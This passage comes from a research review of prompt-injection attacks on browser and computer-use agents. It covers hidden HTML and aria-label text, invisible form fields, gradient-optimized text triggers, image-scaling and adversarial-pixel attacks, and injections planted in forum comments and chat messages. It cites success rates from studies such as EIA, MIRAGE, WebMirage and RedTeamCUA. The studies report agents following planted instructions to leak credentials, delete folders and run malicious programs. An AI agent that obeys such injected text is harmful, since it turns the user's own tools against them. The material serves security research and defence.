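Studies of dark patterns, designs that steer visitors into choices they did not intend, also bear on the second ability. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested agents on 700 tasks containing dark patterns, 100 of them from real websites. The designs steered agents to the bad outcome in over 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer did worse, which is a reason to doubt that greater capability alone will solve the problem. Dark patterns are not quite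 prompt injection, since the site's own designers usually create them, but they also work without openly malicious text.

*SusBench* (2025) added pop-up advertisements with inconspicuous close buttons to live websites. People and screenshot-only agents avoided the advertisements less often than agents built on Browser Use, whose screenshots had a box drawn around the close button. Some clicks on pop-ups may therefore come from agents trying to close them.

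### Results on newer models

Almost all the high attack rates so far come from models that have since been replaced, and newer models resist attacks with an openly stated purpose much better. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) reran a sample of VPI-Bench's pages on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models started the attacker's task in 1 of 30 runs with pop-ups (3.3%) and 5 of 20 runs with emails and chat messages (25%).

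These results come from only 50 runs, so the uncertainty is wide. The 95% intervals are about 0% to 17% for the pop-ups and 9% to 49% for the messages. In nearly all of the failures on messages, the agent headed for Google Drive or Gmail and was stopped by a real login page. Saban notes that an attacker with a fake login page might have got further. Still, pop-ups used to be the most reliable attack on browser-use agents, and in these runs the agent did worse against the messages.

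Saban also wrote a larger set of attacks by hand, including pop-ups, banners and hidden text, and none succeeded in 140 multi-step runs on the same two models. Sonnet 4.6 resisted injection in all 24 runs of a test with four system prompts, one of which told it to follow any notices on the page. The contrast with the 2024 models, which clicked pop-ups after being told to ignore them, suggests that the improvement comes from training. Saban warns that zero successes with hand-written attacks does not guarantee safety, because automated methods can find wording that people would not think of.

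The most recent figures come from *ANGLER* (October 2026), a benchmark in which GPT-4o engaged with pop-ups in 83.3% of cases and the attacker achieved their goal in 42.3%. On each of the benchmark's four types of attack through the web environment, GPT-6.1 Sol engaged in at most 5.4% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in at most 2.3%. Both models were much weaker against what the benchmark classes as direct prompt injection, which succeeded in 32.5% and 32.9% of cases respectively.

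Progress has also been uneven between companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which people attacked agents in many ways, not only with pop-ups. In the computer-use scenarios, 1.1% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 16.2% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

There is much less evidence on how frontier models handle notices that look ordinary. The closest test is one of Saban's handwritten attacks, an identity check styled to match the form the agent was filling in. It failed against both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but the design allowed only four runs. AdaptiveVPI's pages would be a better test, but its published results cover only the three small open models.

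## Text hidden in page code and accessibility trees

An attacker can also put an injection in parts of a page that the browser never displays. A person watching the screen would see nothing unusual, but an agent that reads the page's HTML or accessibility tree receives the hidden text along with the visible text.

Suppose the television seller can set the `aria-label` of the "Add to basket" button. The user sees those words, but the label contains an instruction for AI shopping assistants to enter the buyer's phone number on the seller's site. The text-based harness in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) gives its agent one line per element, with an ID, a role and a name in quotation marks. A normal button might appear as `[214] button "Add to basket"`. The seller's label would replace "Add to basket" in that line, and nothing in the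 line would show that the user sees different words.

The harness then puts these lines into the same prompt as the user's request. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) found that Browser Use added page content at the end of its prompt, with no instructions about untrusted text. According to the paper, injections are more likely to succeed in that position.

An agent that reads raw HTML can also receive metadata, such as the description a page supplies to search engines, and HTML comments. *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (Verma and Yadav, 2025) compared eight hiding places by asking two open models to summarize 140 pages, each with one hidden instruction. The models received both the full HTML and the visible text. Llama 4 Scout followed the instruction on 41 pages (29%) and Gemma 9B on 22 (16%).

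All of these successes came from four of the eight techniques: metadata, comments, transparent text and, in two cases, hidden scripts. Instructions in `display:none` text, `aria-label`s, alt text and encoded attributes never worked, although the models received them too. The location of hidden text therefore seems to affect whether a model acts on it. A page description may be especially effective in this test because it resembles the summary the model has to write. The paper's example instruction was to write like a pirate, so the rates are weak evidence of how models would respond to harmful requests.

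### EIA and invisible form fields

In *EIA*, Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) used hidden page elements to collect personal information. Suppose an agent is about to type the recipient's name on a shop's checkout page. The attacker has added a transparent field near the real one, labelled as the correct place for the name. If the agent types there, a script sends the text to the attacker and removes the field once the agent has stopped typing for one second. The agent can then continue the purchase on a normal page.

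The researchers tried two designs. One adds a new form containing the instruction. The other, called mirror injection, copies the real field's style and naming and puts the instruction in an attribute such as `aria-label`.

The researchers tested the attack on saved copies of pages from Mind2Web, a dataset of tasks on 137 real websites. They used 177 steps that involved personal information. An attack succeeded if the agent chose the planted field and typed almost exactly the right information into it.

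Their agent, SeeAct, chooses each action in two stages. If *i* is the screenshot, *h* the HTML, *T* the user's task and *A* the agent's earlier actions, then

- planned action = π₁(*i*, *T*, *A*)
- executed action = π₂(*i*, *h*, planned action, *T*, *A*)

In the first stage, the model looks at the screenshot and describes what to do next, such as typing a name in the recipient field. In the second stage, it matches that description to an element in the HTML. A transparent field changes the HTML but leaves the screenshot almost the same, so it can influence where the agent types but not what it has decided to type.

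The highest success rate was 70%, with GPT-4V and a mirrored field directly above the real one. The same field succeeded in 25% of cases when placed directly below the real one and in 4% at the bottom of the page. The 70% is the best of 24 combinations of design and position for GPT-4V, and the designs averaged between 38% and 45%.

Against two weaker models, LLaVA versions with 72 billion and 7 billion parameters, the attack had success rates of at most 49% and 16%. These models also completed fewer steps correctly without an attack (55% and 10%, compared with 78% for GPT-4V). Liao and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. But the attack requires the agent to type the right information, so it can also fail because a weak agent makes mistakes.

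The researchers also tried to steal the user's entire request, which might include a travel route, a date and an email address. With a transparent injection, the success rate was zero, because the agent had already chosen, in its first stage, to type only the name or other detail the page required. When they raised the opacity to 0.2, making the text faintly visible in the screenshot, the rate rose to as much as 16% with GPT-4V. It stayed at zero with the other two models, which were worse at reading text in images.

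Adding a warning about prompt injection to the agent's system prompt made almost no difference. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, flagged none of the altered pages. A user might still notice an odd gap if the attacker fits the transparent field carelessly, because the field takes up space on the page.

EIA assumes that the attacker can change the website's code, either as a malicious developer or through a contaminated library the site uses. *MIRAGE* (2026), which presents a competing image-based attack, calls the need to modify HTML directly "largely impractical under a realistic threat model".

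The attack behind the 70% result also gives the attacker little they could not already get. As Liao and colleagues acknowledge, someone with that much control could use ordinary malicious scripts to capture whatever a visitor types into the real form. Those scripts could not capture the user's full request to the agent, because it never appears on the page, but EIA obtained that request only when the injection was faintly visible.

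### Optimized strings in the accessibility tree

EIA's labels are ordinary sentences. *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (Johnson, Pham and Le, 2025) instead uses an algorithm to find strings, called triggers, that make a model output a particular action but need not make sense to a human reader. The paper's agent uses Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and BrowserGym, an open-source framework that supplies the accessibility tree.

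For a single prompt, let *x*_pre be the text before the trigger, *x*_trig the trigger and *x*_post the text after it. Let *y* be the action the attacker wants, such as clicking a particular advertisement. To make one trigger work for many user tasks, the researchers minimized this sum over *n* prompts:

−Σᵢ log *p*(*y* | *x*_preⁱ ‖ *x*_trig ‖ *x*_postⁱ)

Here ‖ joins pieces of text, and *p* is the probability that the model outputs *y*. A lower sum means the model is more likely to choose the attacker's action across the tasks. The search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the model's weights to find promising replacements for individual tokens, the small units of text that the model processes. It tests a batch of candidates each round.

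The researchers optimized one trigger for each of five real websites, using 25 user tasks per site, and tested it on 200 tasks. The lowest success rate was 83%, on a tour company's site where the target was a banner advertisement. On other sites, the triggers made the agent close a Google Translate tab or refuse to play chess. The attack tended to fail when the user's task had one obvious action, such as following the tour company on Twitter.

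They also looked for a trigger that would work on login pages in general. They optimized it on copies of eight pages and tested it on eleven others. It extracted both the username and the password on three of the eleven, and at least one of them on six. The trigger was in a pop-up box that represented a malicious browser extension. As with EIA, an attacker with this access has simpler options, because an extension that can rewrite a login page can usually read the password directly.

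The attacker needs access to the model's weights, control over some HTML that the agent will read, and knowledge of the agent's command format, because the targeted output must be a valid command. The website triggers did not work on the two other models that Johnson and colleagues tried, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Earlier work had found more transferable triggers by optimizing on several models at once, but Johnson and colleagues did not test this on their web agent. They expect a closed product to be much less susceptible if it conceals its model and changes its command format.

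Hiding a trigger may also keep it from reaching the agent. The researchers optimized theirs by inserting it into finished prompts, which assumes that it will survive the page's conversion into an accessibility tree. They suggest hiding it with transparent text or CSS. Transparent text should survive the conversion, but text with `display:none` normally would not.

### The risk framework report

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a Shanghai AI Laboratory report from February 2026, describes more recent tests. Liu, Yu and colleagues used 30 test pages to attack OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can run commands and control a browser.

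Twelve pages imitated parts of a legitimate platform, such as its pricing page or documentation, and each hid instructions with a different technique. One combined CSS clipping, which removes the text from the screen, with `aria-hidden`, which removes it from the accessibility tree. The agent can then receive it only from the page's code or text extracted from that code. Other pages used comments, metadata, hidden form inputs or nearly transparent text one pixel high. The instructions told the agent to do things like hand over access tokens or save a secret passphrase in its long-term memory.

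The other 18 pages imitated outside services, such as banks and email clients. They used social engineering, including countdown timers and false claims of authority, to get the agent to submit its system prompt and API key (a credential for using a paid service). The scripts behind these attacks could also be invisible, as in the report's example of a fake patient portal.

The table gives the attack success rate across all 30 pages, with the corresponding number of pages in brackets.

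| Model | Initial instructions | Revised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 3.33% (1) | 0% (0) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.33% (7) | 13.33% (4) |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 36.67% (11) | 33.33% (10) |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.33% (16) | 33.33% (10) |

The revised instructions come from an experiment on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where OpenClaw agents could rewrite their own standing instructions. All four models received the version that a MiniMax-M2.1 agent had written. The rates fell for every model, although for two of them the difference was a single page.

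These figures cannot show how well `aria-hidden` text works, because the report combines all the techniques into one rate. Even the 16 successes against Qwen3-32B could all have come from the 18 phishing pages. The researchers tested only open models, four in total.

### Results on frontier models

Evidence on newer closed models is more encouraging but just as hard to separate by technique. Saban's handwritten attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 included hidden text, and none succeeded. Anthropic's published attack success rates for Claude in Chrome do not separate hidden attacks from visible ones.

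The largest recent test is *BrowseSafe++* (October 2026). Chen, Zhang and colleagues collected injections, most of which a deployed browser agent had encountered on real websites, and rebuilt the pages around them to protect privacy. They tried 1,024 of the resulting tasks on seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The original injections succeeded in 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model.

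The researchers then let an automated attacker revise each failed injection, for up to 64 attempts in total. Using feedback on the agent's behaviour, the attacker could change the injection's wording, formatting or position. At least one attempt succeeded in 30.66% of tasks against Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five. The rates were lower, at 7.90% for Sonnet 5 and 28.52% for GPT-5.5, when the attacker had to change something such as a file or a message rather than just the agent's answer.

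However, BrowseSafe++ is not a clean test of hidden text, because it compares the same attack across HTML, Markdown (a simple text format), the accessibility tree and a screenshot, and every original injection had to appear in all four. If one did not, the researchers moved it elsewhere on the page or discarded it. The dataset labels 586 injections as hidden text and 246 as HTML comments, but if the check worked, even those appeared in the screenshot.

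### What can stop hidden text

The website can remove hidden text before an agent reads the page. If the television shop stores descriptions as plain text, any code the seller types will appear on the page as ordinary characters. A shop that permits some formatting can still delete styles and attributes. The "Add to basket" button is normally part of the shop's template, so a seller could not change its `aria-label`. A seller could more plausibly hide instructions in the alt text of a product photo, if the shop lets sellers write it.

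The harness can also filter invisible elements out of the page. The release of Browser Use described earlier treats elements with zero opacity as not visible, which should exclude EIA's fields. Liao and colleagues object that many legitimate elements start out transparent, for example before an animation, and that removing them all could break a site. This is less of a problem for an agent that rereads the page at every step, since it would receive the element once it became visible.

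An `aria-label` on a visible element is harder to filter because an agent that relies on text may need it. If a button shows only a magnifying glass, for example, such an agent cannot tell what the button does without the label. Stripping the HTML tags to leave plain text would remove these labels but keep other hidden text, such as text with `display:none`.

An agent that sees only screenshots can't read text hidden in a page's code, as long as the text leaves no trace in the pixels. But many deployed agents also read the page's text. According to Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, the Claude extension runs scripts inside web pages to observe the DOM and extract content. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes how researchers at Brave, a browser company, used white text and HTML comments to control Perplexity's Comet browser.

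Giving an agent a screenshot as well as the page's code does not automatically protect it. SeeAct received both when it chose where to type and still selected transparent fields. To detect EIA, it would have had to check that the field it selected in the HTML was also visible in the screenshot.

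## Images altered to carry instructions or steer clicks

The television seller also controls the product photo. An attacker can hide words in a photo so that the model will read them but the user won't notice them. An attacker can also change the pixels slightly, without adding any words, to make the model more likely to take a particular action.

Words hidden in an image are an ordinary prompt injection, because the model has to read the instruction and follow it. Pixel changes act directly on the model's calculations, so a person or a filter has no sentence to find. Some researchers also call this prompt injection, although the image contains no instruction.

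### Words that appear when an image shrinks

The simplest way to hide words in a picture is to write them in nearly the background colour. The security company Trail of Bits described a less obvious method in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025). Its researchers made images that look harmless at full size but show a written instruction once an AI product shrinks them for its model.

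Suppose software shrinks an image from 8×8 pixels to 2×2 before passing it to a model. Each pixel in the small image replaces a 4×4 block of the original. The simplest method, called nearest neighbour, copies one pixel from each block and discards the other 15, so the model receives only 4 of the original 64 pixels. If those four are black and the other 60 are white, a person sees a white square with a few dark specks, but the model receives a solid black square. In a larger image, the copied pixels can spell out words.

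Two other common methods, bilinear and bicubic interpolation, calculate each new pixel from several old ones. Bicubic interpolation uses 16 and gives some of them more weight than others. The attacker therefore has to work out which combination of changes will produce the desired small image. Software libraries also implement these methods differently, so Trail of Bits used test patterns to determine how each product resized images before attacking it.

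The attack worked on these products:

- Gemini's website and its programming interface
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's platform for developers
- Genspark, an AI agent service
- Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent

In the Gemini CLI demonstration, a user uploaded an image and the agent emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The agent was connected to Zapier, a service that links apps, through a default configuration that approved every action automatically. Without that setting, the user would have had a chance to refuse. Checking the image might not have helped, because Gemini CLI showed no preview and Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size version.

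Trail of Bits recommends that products limit the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. If a product has to transform an image, it should show the user exactly what the model will receive. Switching to a less vulnerable resizing method is not a reliable fix, because the attack is not limited to these three methods. The company considers the strongest defence to be requiring the user's confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. That would also help against most of the other injections described so far. The 2025 Black Hat Europe talk on the same work, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, adds dithering and audio processing to the steps an attacker might exploit.

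The Trail of Bits disclosure is stronger evidence about uploaded files than about web pages, because users gave the image to the product in the demonstrations it describes in detail. A photo on a web page would be harder to exploit. The browser may resize the photo to fit the page, and if that reveals the words, the user can see them too. The harness then shrinks the whole screenshot, and which pixels it keeps depends on the photo's position on the screen. A screenshot may also need less shrinking than a large upload. Halving its width and height by nearest neighbour keeps one pixel in four, so the hidden pattern would make up 25% of what the user sees instead of 6%.

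### Pixel changes that steer the model

Researchers have known for more than a decade that tiny changes to an image can make a vision model misidentify what the image shows. An attacker targeting a web agent instead looks for changes that make the agent take a particular action, such as clicking a certain button.

Let *x* be the pixels of the page and δ the attacker's changes to them. Let *S* stand for everything that happens to the pixels before they reach the model, including capture and resizing. If *g* is the user's task, *H* the agent's earlier actions and *y* the action the attacker wants, the attacker looks for the δ that minimizes

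−Σ log *p*(*y* | *g*, *S*(*x* + δ), *H*)

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value *i*, and δᵢ = 0 outside the area the attacker controls.

Johnson and colleagues minimized the same kind of sum to find their text triggers. Here the sum covers the tasks, histories and screens that the attacker expects. The limit ε keeps the changes small. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and a common limit of 16/255 lets each value change by at most 16 in either direction.

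The usual method is projected gradient descent. The attacker calculates how a small change in each colour value would affect the sum, moves all the values slightly in the direction that lowers it, and brings any that exceed the limit back within it. The attacker repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The attacker needs the model's weights and must be able to calculate how the output of every operation in *S* responds to small changes in its input.

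That second requirement is a problem on a real web page, where the attacker can change the page but not the screenshot. Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) point out in *WebInject* that a monitor's colour profile alters the page's pixel values before they appear in a screenshot. The conversion software returns the new colours but not the gradients the attacker needs. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to imitate the conversion for each type of monitor, using 16,240 pairs of before-and-after images. They also replaced the model's resizing step with one that allows gradients.

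In 96% to 98% of cases, the attack with these substitutes made five open models output a click at exactly the coordinates the attacker had chosen. When the researchers instead calculated the changes for the screenshot and applied them directly to the page, the success rate was zero on all five models.

WebInject requires control of the page's source code, and its changes can cover the whole visible page. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may therefore not be possible on trustworthy sites such as Amazon. An attacker who controls the entire page can also decide what appears at the chosen coordinates, so the main benefit of the attack is that the page still looks normal to visitors.

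### Attacks confined to one region

An attacker who can only post or upload an image controls much less of the screen. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) limited their changes to a patch covering about one-seventh of the screenshot, either in a social media post or in a desktop background. The patch made agents running on Llama 3.2 Vision write one of two short malicious programs, which the agents' software then ran. One program exhausted the computer's memory and the other opened a pornographic website.

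A patch optimized for one task on one screen always worked there and often worked for other tasks on that screen, but never on a different screen. Patches optimized across 12 tasks and 12 screens also worked on 12 new tasks and 12 new screens. They succeeded every time if the model always chose its most likely next token, and 75% to 90% of the time if it chose more randomly.

In *MIRAGE*, the attacker controls a square of about 300×300 pixels, such as an advertisement or a seller's photo. The square covers about a tenth of each 720p screenshot in the tests.

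The attack uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. It adds some noise to an ordinary picture, then has the model remove it while adjusting the result so that the agent becomes more likely to choose the target action. The attack runs only the last 30% of the usual process, so the picture keeps its subject. A second part of the objective pushes the model away from its normal path, because the search otherwise tends to get stuck. The attack also makes small changes to the darkest 30% of the region's pixels, where people are less likely to notice them.

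Each image took about an hour to make. The attack succeeded in 95.7% of cases on one model, LLaVA-1.6. Without the diffusion model, the success rate fell to 73.6%. Letting the small pixel changes cover the whole region raised the rate from 95.7% to 97.4%.

The researchers used 163 tasks from Mind2Web, covering all of its websites. For each task, Gemini generated an action that an advertiser might want, such as clicking a button inside an advertisement, and people checked the results. Most tests used SeeAct, the two-stage agent from the EIA experiments. The table gives the success rate at each stage, in percent.

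| Agent and model | Describes the attacker's action | Selects the attacker's element |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct, LLaVA-1.6 | 95.7 | 90.4 |
| SeeAct, Llama 3.2 11B | 95.0 | 70.2 |
| SeeAct, Phi-4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| SeeAct, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 97.1 | 95.6 |

OpenClaw, running Browser Use with the same Qwen model, chooses its action in a single stage, and the attack succeeded in 98.5% of cases.

The second column is the better measure of harm, because describing the attacker's action has no effect by itself. Llama often described that action and then selected a different element.

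The same study also tested a rebuilt version of WebInject, because the original code was not available. On SeeAct, the rebuilt version made the agent select the attacker's element in 17.2% to 75.4% of cases, depending on the model, even though the attack could alter the full screen. The original study reported at least 96%, so a high success rate on one set-up is evidently a poor guide to the rate on another. The two studies used different pages, target actions and screen sizes, and the rebuilt version left out the optimization for several monitors.

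*MIRAGE* reports that its attack works less well when the agent uses a different screen resolution, and suggests optimizing each image over many sizes and crops.

### When the rest of the page changes

The television seller cannot choose which products appear next to the photo. If the agent uses numbered labels, the photo might be number 3 on one visit and number 7 on the next. An image that makes the model output "click 3" would send the agent to a competitor's listing on the second visit.

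Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, built an attack called WebMirage (a different system from MIRAGE) to deal with this. Before optimizing, they identify interchangeable positions on the page, such as the places in a grid of products. At each optimization step, they move the attacker's photo to one of these positions, fill the others with competing photos, and rebuild the list of labels. The target action is always to click the label currently on the attacker's photo.

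The researchers also examined how the agent's software handles the model's reply. A reply may include a paragraph of reasoning, but the software extracts only the action and the label. They analyzed the code to find which words affect the click and optimized only for those. This shortened the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised the average success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

The experiments covered 1,710 tasks on 13 public websites, including Amazon, Airbnb and Care.com, and 540 on VisualWebArena's imitation shop. On the public sites, the researchers replaced one image in their own browser and uploaded nothing. They kept only tasks that the agent had completed without an attack by choosing an item other than the attack's target, so every successful attack changed the agent's choice.

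| Agent | WebMirage (%) | Best earlier attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 90.0 | 16.7 |
| WebVoyager | 85.4 | 17.9 |
| VisualWebArena, accessibility tree | 96.2 | 18.4 |
| VisualWebArena, numbered labels | 95.8 | 16.6 |

These rates are for page layouts used to optimize the attack. On new layouts, SeeAct's rates fell by 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points for shopping, accommodation and tutoring, and by 5.2 to 8.1 points for home services. In a separate test, rewording the user's request lowered the average from 94.1% to 89.8%.

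After selecting the attacker's item, SeeAct went on to complete the purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9% of tasks. When it did not finish, the cause in nine out of ten cases was a loading error, a pop-up or a login page.

WebMirage makes an agent prefer one item among several that could suit the user. This effect is narrower than that of the malicious patches of Aichberger and colleagues, which made an agent run a program. When the attacker's item was on the page but irrelevant to the request, agents chose it in only 1.8% to 3.0% of decisions. The television seller could use the attack to win sales from competitors, but these experiments do not show that the attack could extract the buyer's phone number.

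Han and colleagues found that the average success rate rose from 62.8% when the photo covered 2% of the screenshot to 85.3% at 5% and 97.4% at 10%. Image size may be one reason the attack did worst on home services, where listings have small thumbnails. Halving the limit on pixel changes from 16/255 to 8/255 lowered the average success rate on shopping tasks from 93.8% to 73.2%.

The tested defences either did little or damaged the agent. Compressing every product image as a JPEG left the attack success rate at 75.2%, and blurring left it at 82.5%. Strong random noise lowered it to 45.7%, but the agent then completed only 58.5% of its tasks without an attack. Replacing the labels with random six-character codes reduced the attack success rate on SeeAct's shopping tasks to 11.7%, but accuracy without an attack fell from 100% to 15.9%.

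Three defences designed for other kinds of attack left WebMirage's success rate between 86.5% and 91.9%. They check for injected text, misleading captions or risky actions, but WebMirage adds no text to the page, and clicking on a product is an ordinary action for a shopping agent.

### Models the attacker has not seen

The attacks described since WebInject all use the weights of the model that runs the agent. The models behind the main commercial agents are closed, so an attacker would have to optimize an image on another model and hope it also works on the closed one.

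In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested altered images on agents running OpenAI's closed models. Their benchmark, VisualWebArena-Adv, has 200 tasks on imitation shopping, classifieds and forum sites. The attacker is an ordinary user of the site who can alter one image that covers less than 5% of the page's pixels. The attacker might try to make the agent add the wrong product to the basket or report the wrong colour.

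Some of their agents use a small open model, called a captioner, to describe each image before the main model decides what to do. The attacker can optimize an image against the captioner so that its description contains an instruction. In the experiments with GPT-4o, this worked for 92% of captions, and GPT-4o then received the instruction as text. The attacker achieved their goal in 31% of tasks with GPT-4o and 67% with GPT-4V. The attacker didn't need the main model's weights, so keeping them secret gave no protection here.

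Without an open captioner, the researchers used CLIP models, which measure how closely an image matches text. They altered the image until four CLIP models matched it to the attacker's text, hoping GPT-4o would interpret it similarly. The attack succeeded in 19% of tasks when GPT-4o wrote its own captions and in 10% when it had no captions. In a separate simulation, the success rate ranged from 13% for a small image with accurate text beside it to 55% for a larger image without such text. An agent viewing a single product photo at full size may therefore be more vulnerable than one viewing a crowded page.

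The table compares the five studies. "Known models" are those whose weights the attacker used, and "other models" are those the attacker did not optimize for.

| Study | Weights used | Area controlled | ASR with known models | ASR on other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, captioner attack | Open captioner | One image, under 5% of the page | 31% (GPT-4o) and 67% (GPT-4V), through the captioner | Not applicable |
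| Wu and colleagues, CLIP attack | Four CLIP models | One image, under 5% of the page | Not applicable | 10–19% (GPT-4o) |
| Wang and colleagues | Agent's model | Whole visible page | 96–98% | 1.6–7.4% in MIRAGE's rebuilt version |
| Aichberger and colleagues | Agent's model | About one-seventh of the screen | 75–100% on new tasks and screens | Failed on the one model tested |
| *MIRAGE* | Agent's model | About 300×300 pixels | 70–99% | 8.4–14.6% |
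| Han and colleagues | Agent's model | One image | 85–96% | 81–94% in the same family, 4.5–24% in others |

*MIRAGE* provides the most direct evidence on newer closed models. Images optimized on LLaVA succeeded in 8.4% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 13.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers also tested the instruction as visible text in the same region. The plainest version succeeded in 13.5% of cases on GPT-5.4, more often than the optimized images. On Gemini, a version that told the agent to ignore its previous instructions succeeded in 12.3% of cases, almost the same rate as the images. On these two models, an hour of optimization gave the attacker almost no advantage over visible text except concealment.

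Those rates are not an upper limit, because each image was optimized on only one model. Aichberger and colleagues optimized a single patch on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision, and it worked on all three in at least 92% of cases. It failed on a fourth, closely related version. Optimizing on several models helps with those models, but this result gives little reason to expect success on a closed model.

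Han and colleagues found that attacks transferred much better between related models, with success rates of 81.2% to 93.5%. They attribute this to shared features, since related models often use the same image-processing components. The Llama patch may also have transferred less well partly because it had to make the model reproduce a 33-token program exactly, while WebMirage needs only a short click command. A company that builds its agent on a modified open model should not assume that the modifications will protect the agent.

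An attacker facing a commercial agent would also have to guess how its harness works, including its screen resolution, resizing method and action format. WebMirage was designed for agents that choose from a list of elements, and the study excludes the many computer-use agents that click on coordinates. Most of the models in these white-box experiments are small, and some date from 2023. The high success rates are good evidence about agents that run on these open models or close relatives, but they don't show how often the attacks would succeed against Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT.

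Image-scaling attacks worked on commercial products because the attacker needs to know only how the product resizes images, not the model's weights. But the model still has to obey the hidden words that resizing reveals, and newer models have become much better at refusing written injections. Training a model to distrust instructions may do little against pixel changes that don't contain any.

Aichberger and colleagues argue that even a success rate of one in a million could compromise hundreds of systems if agents become as popular as chatbots. The arithmetic is right for hundreds of millions of users, but it assumes that every user's agent encounters a malicious image. It also treats success as a matter of chance for each user. Users of a popular agent may share the same underlying model, so an image that fails against that model may fail for nearly all of them, while one that works could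 succeed against a large share of those who encounter it.

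## Notifications, files and other content on the desktop

An agent that controls a whole computer reads emails, chat messages, documents, file names and notifications on screen as well as web pages, and other people can write some of that text. The agent can also do more with what it reads than an agent limited to a browser.

Suppose a user asks an agent to install a program by following the advice in a forum thread. A stranger has added a comment claiming that the installation will fail unless the user first deletes a system folder. Unlike a browser agent, a computer-use agent can open the terminal and delete the folder.

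A prompt injection can cause damage after the agent's task has ended. In a case study from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, an agent followed an email's instructions to put an attacker's folder first in the list of folders the computer searches for commands. A malicious program in that folder could later run in place of an ordinary one. According to *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which includes tests on Windows 11, such changes are hard to distinguish from legitimate administration because they use the same tools.

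### Who can write to the screen

| Who controls the text | What they can write |
|---|---|
| Anyone who can send a message or post | Emails, texts, chat messages, forum comments, calendar invitations, and the previews of these that appear in notifications |
| Someone who shares a file | The file's name and contents |
| Software already running on the machine | Notifications, dialogs and windows of its own, including fake system warnings |

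Notifications have two rows in the table because a stranger can choose the words in a message preview but not its layout, while a program on the machine has more control over how and when its content appears.

Text from outside can also end up in places that seem private. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) notes that a calendar entry may come from an external invitation or a subscription, and a local file from an email attachment or a download. An attacker can therefore put text in either one without having access to the device.

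An attacker whose software is already running on the device may have simpler options than prompt injection. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026) describes how an Android app with no special permissions could intercept text that several phone agents typed. But an ordinary phone app usually can't operate other apps, so it could still do more by misleading an agent that can.

### RedTeamCUA's design

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is the largest of these desktop tests. It connected a virtual machine running Ubuntu Linux to replicas of three web services: a file-sharing site (OwnCloud), a forum resembling Reddit, and a workplace chat service (RocketChat). The agent could then carry an instruction from a website to the virtual machine without endangering a real computer.

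The user's nine goals involve installing software, changing system settings or setting up a project, with help from one of the web services. The attacker's 24 goals include stealing local files, deleting or altering data, and shutting down services. Pairing each user goal with each attacker goal gives 216 combinations, and each combination has four versions, for a total of 864 cases. The versions differ in whether the user's request is general or specific and whether the attacker's instruction is in ordinary language or code.

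The attacker can write only where the service accepts text from users, such as a comment, a chat message or a shared file, so can't use pop-ups. The attacker doesn't know the user's request, but guesses what someone reading that page will want and plants text that presents the harmful step as necessary for that task. The guess is assumed to be right in all the cases, so they test the attack under conditions that favour the attacker.

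In the main experiment, the agent started on the page with the injection, so that failing to reach the page would not be mistaken for resisting the attack. Scripts checked the state of the machine afterwards, and a language model judged whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task. The researchers ran each case three times and counted the attack as successful if any run succeeded.

| Agent | Attack success rate (%) | Attempt rate (%) |
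|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.2 | 92.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer-use version | 42.9 | 64.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer-use version | 31.2 | 74.4 |
| Operator, with every check approved | 30.9 | 47.8 |
| Operator | 7.6 | 14.1 |

An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs, so Claude's 42.9% could correspond to an average rate per run as low as 14.3%. These percentages are therefore not directly comparable with VPI-Bench's averages.

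Operator, an OpenAI agent from 2025, asked the user to confirm critical actions and paused when it detected a possible injection. Its 7.6% attack success rate assumes that the user then stopped the attack. When the researchers had Operator continue as if an inattentive user had approved everything, the rate rose to 30.9%. Much of Operator's advantage therefore depended on the user paying attention.

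Claude Sonnet 3.7 tried to steal data in about half of the relevant cases on the file-sharing site and the forum, but never succeeded. On the chat service, where it could send the data in a message, it succeeded in 26.7% of cases. The agents were much better at deleting folders, because that often takes a single command.

Liao, Jones and colleagues suggest that agents also trust a direct message more than a public comment. Their results for most agents fit this explanation, but Operator was most vulnerable on the file-sharing site. The attack worked less often when the user's request was more specific, perhaps because the agent had less reason to rely on a stranger's advice.

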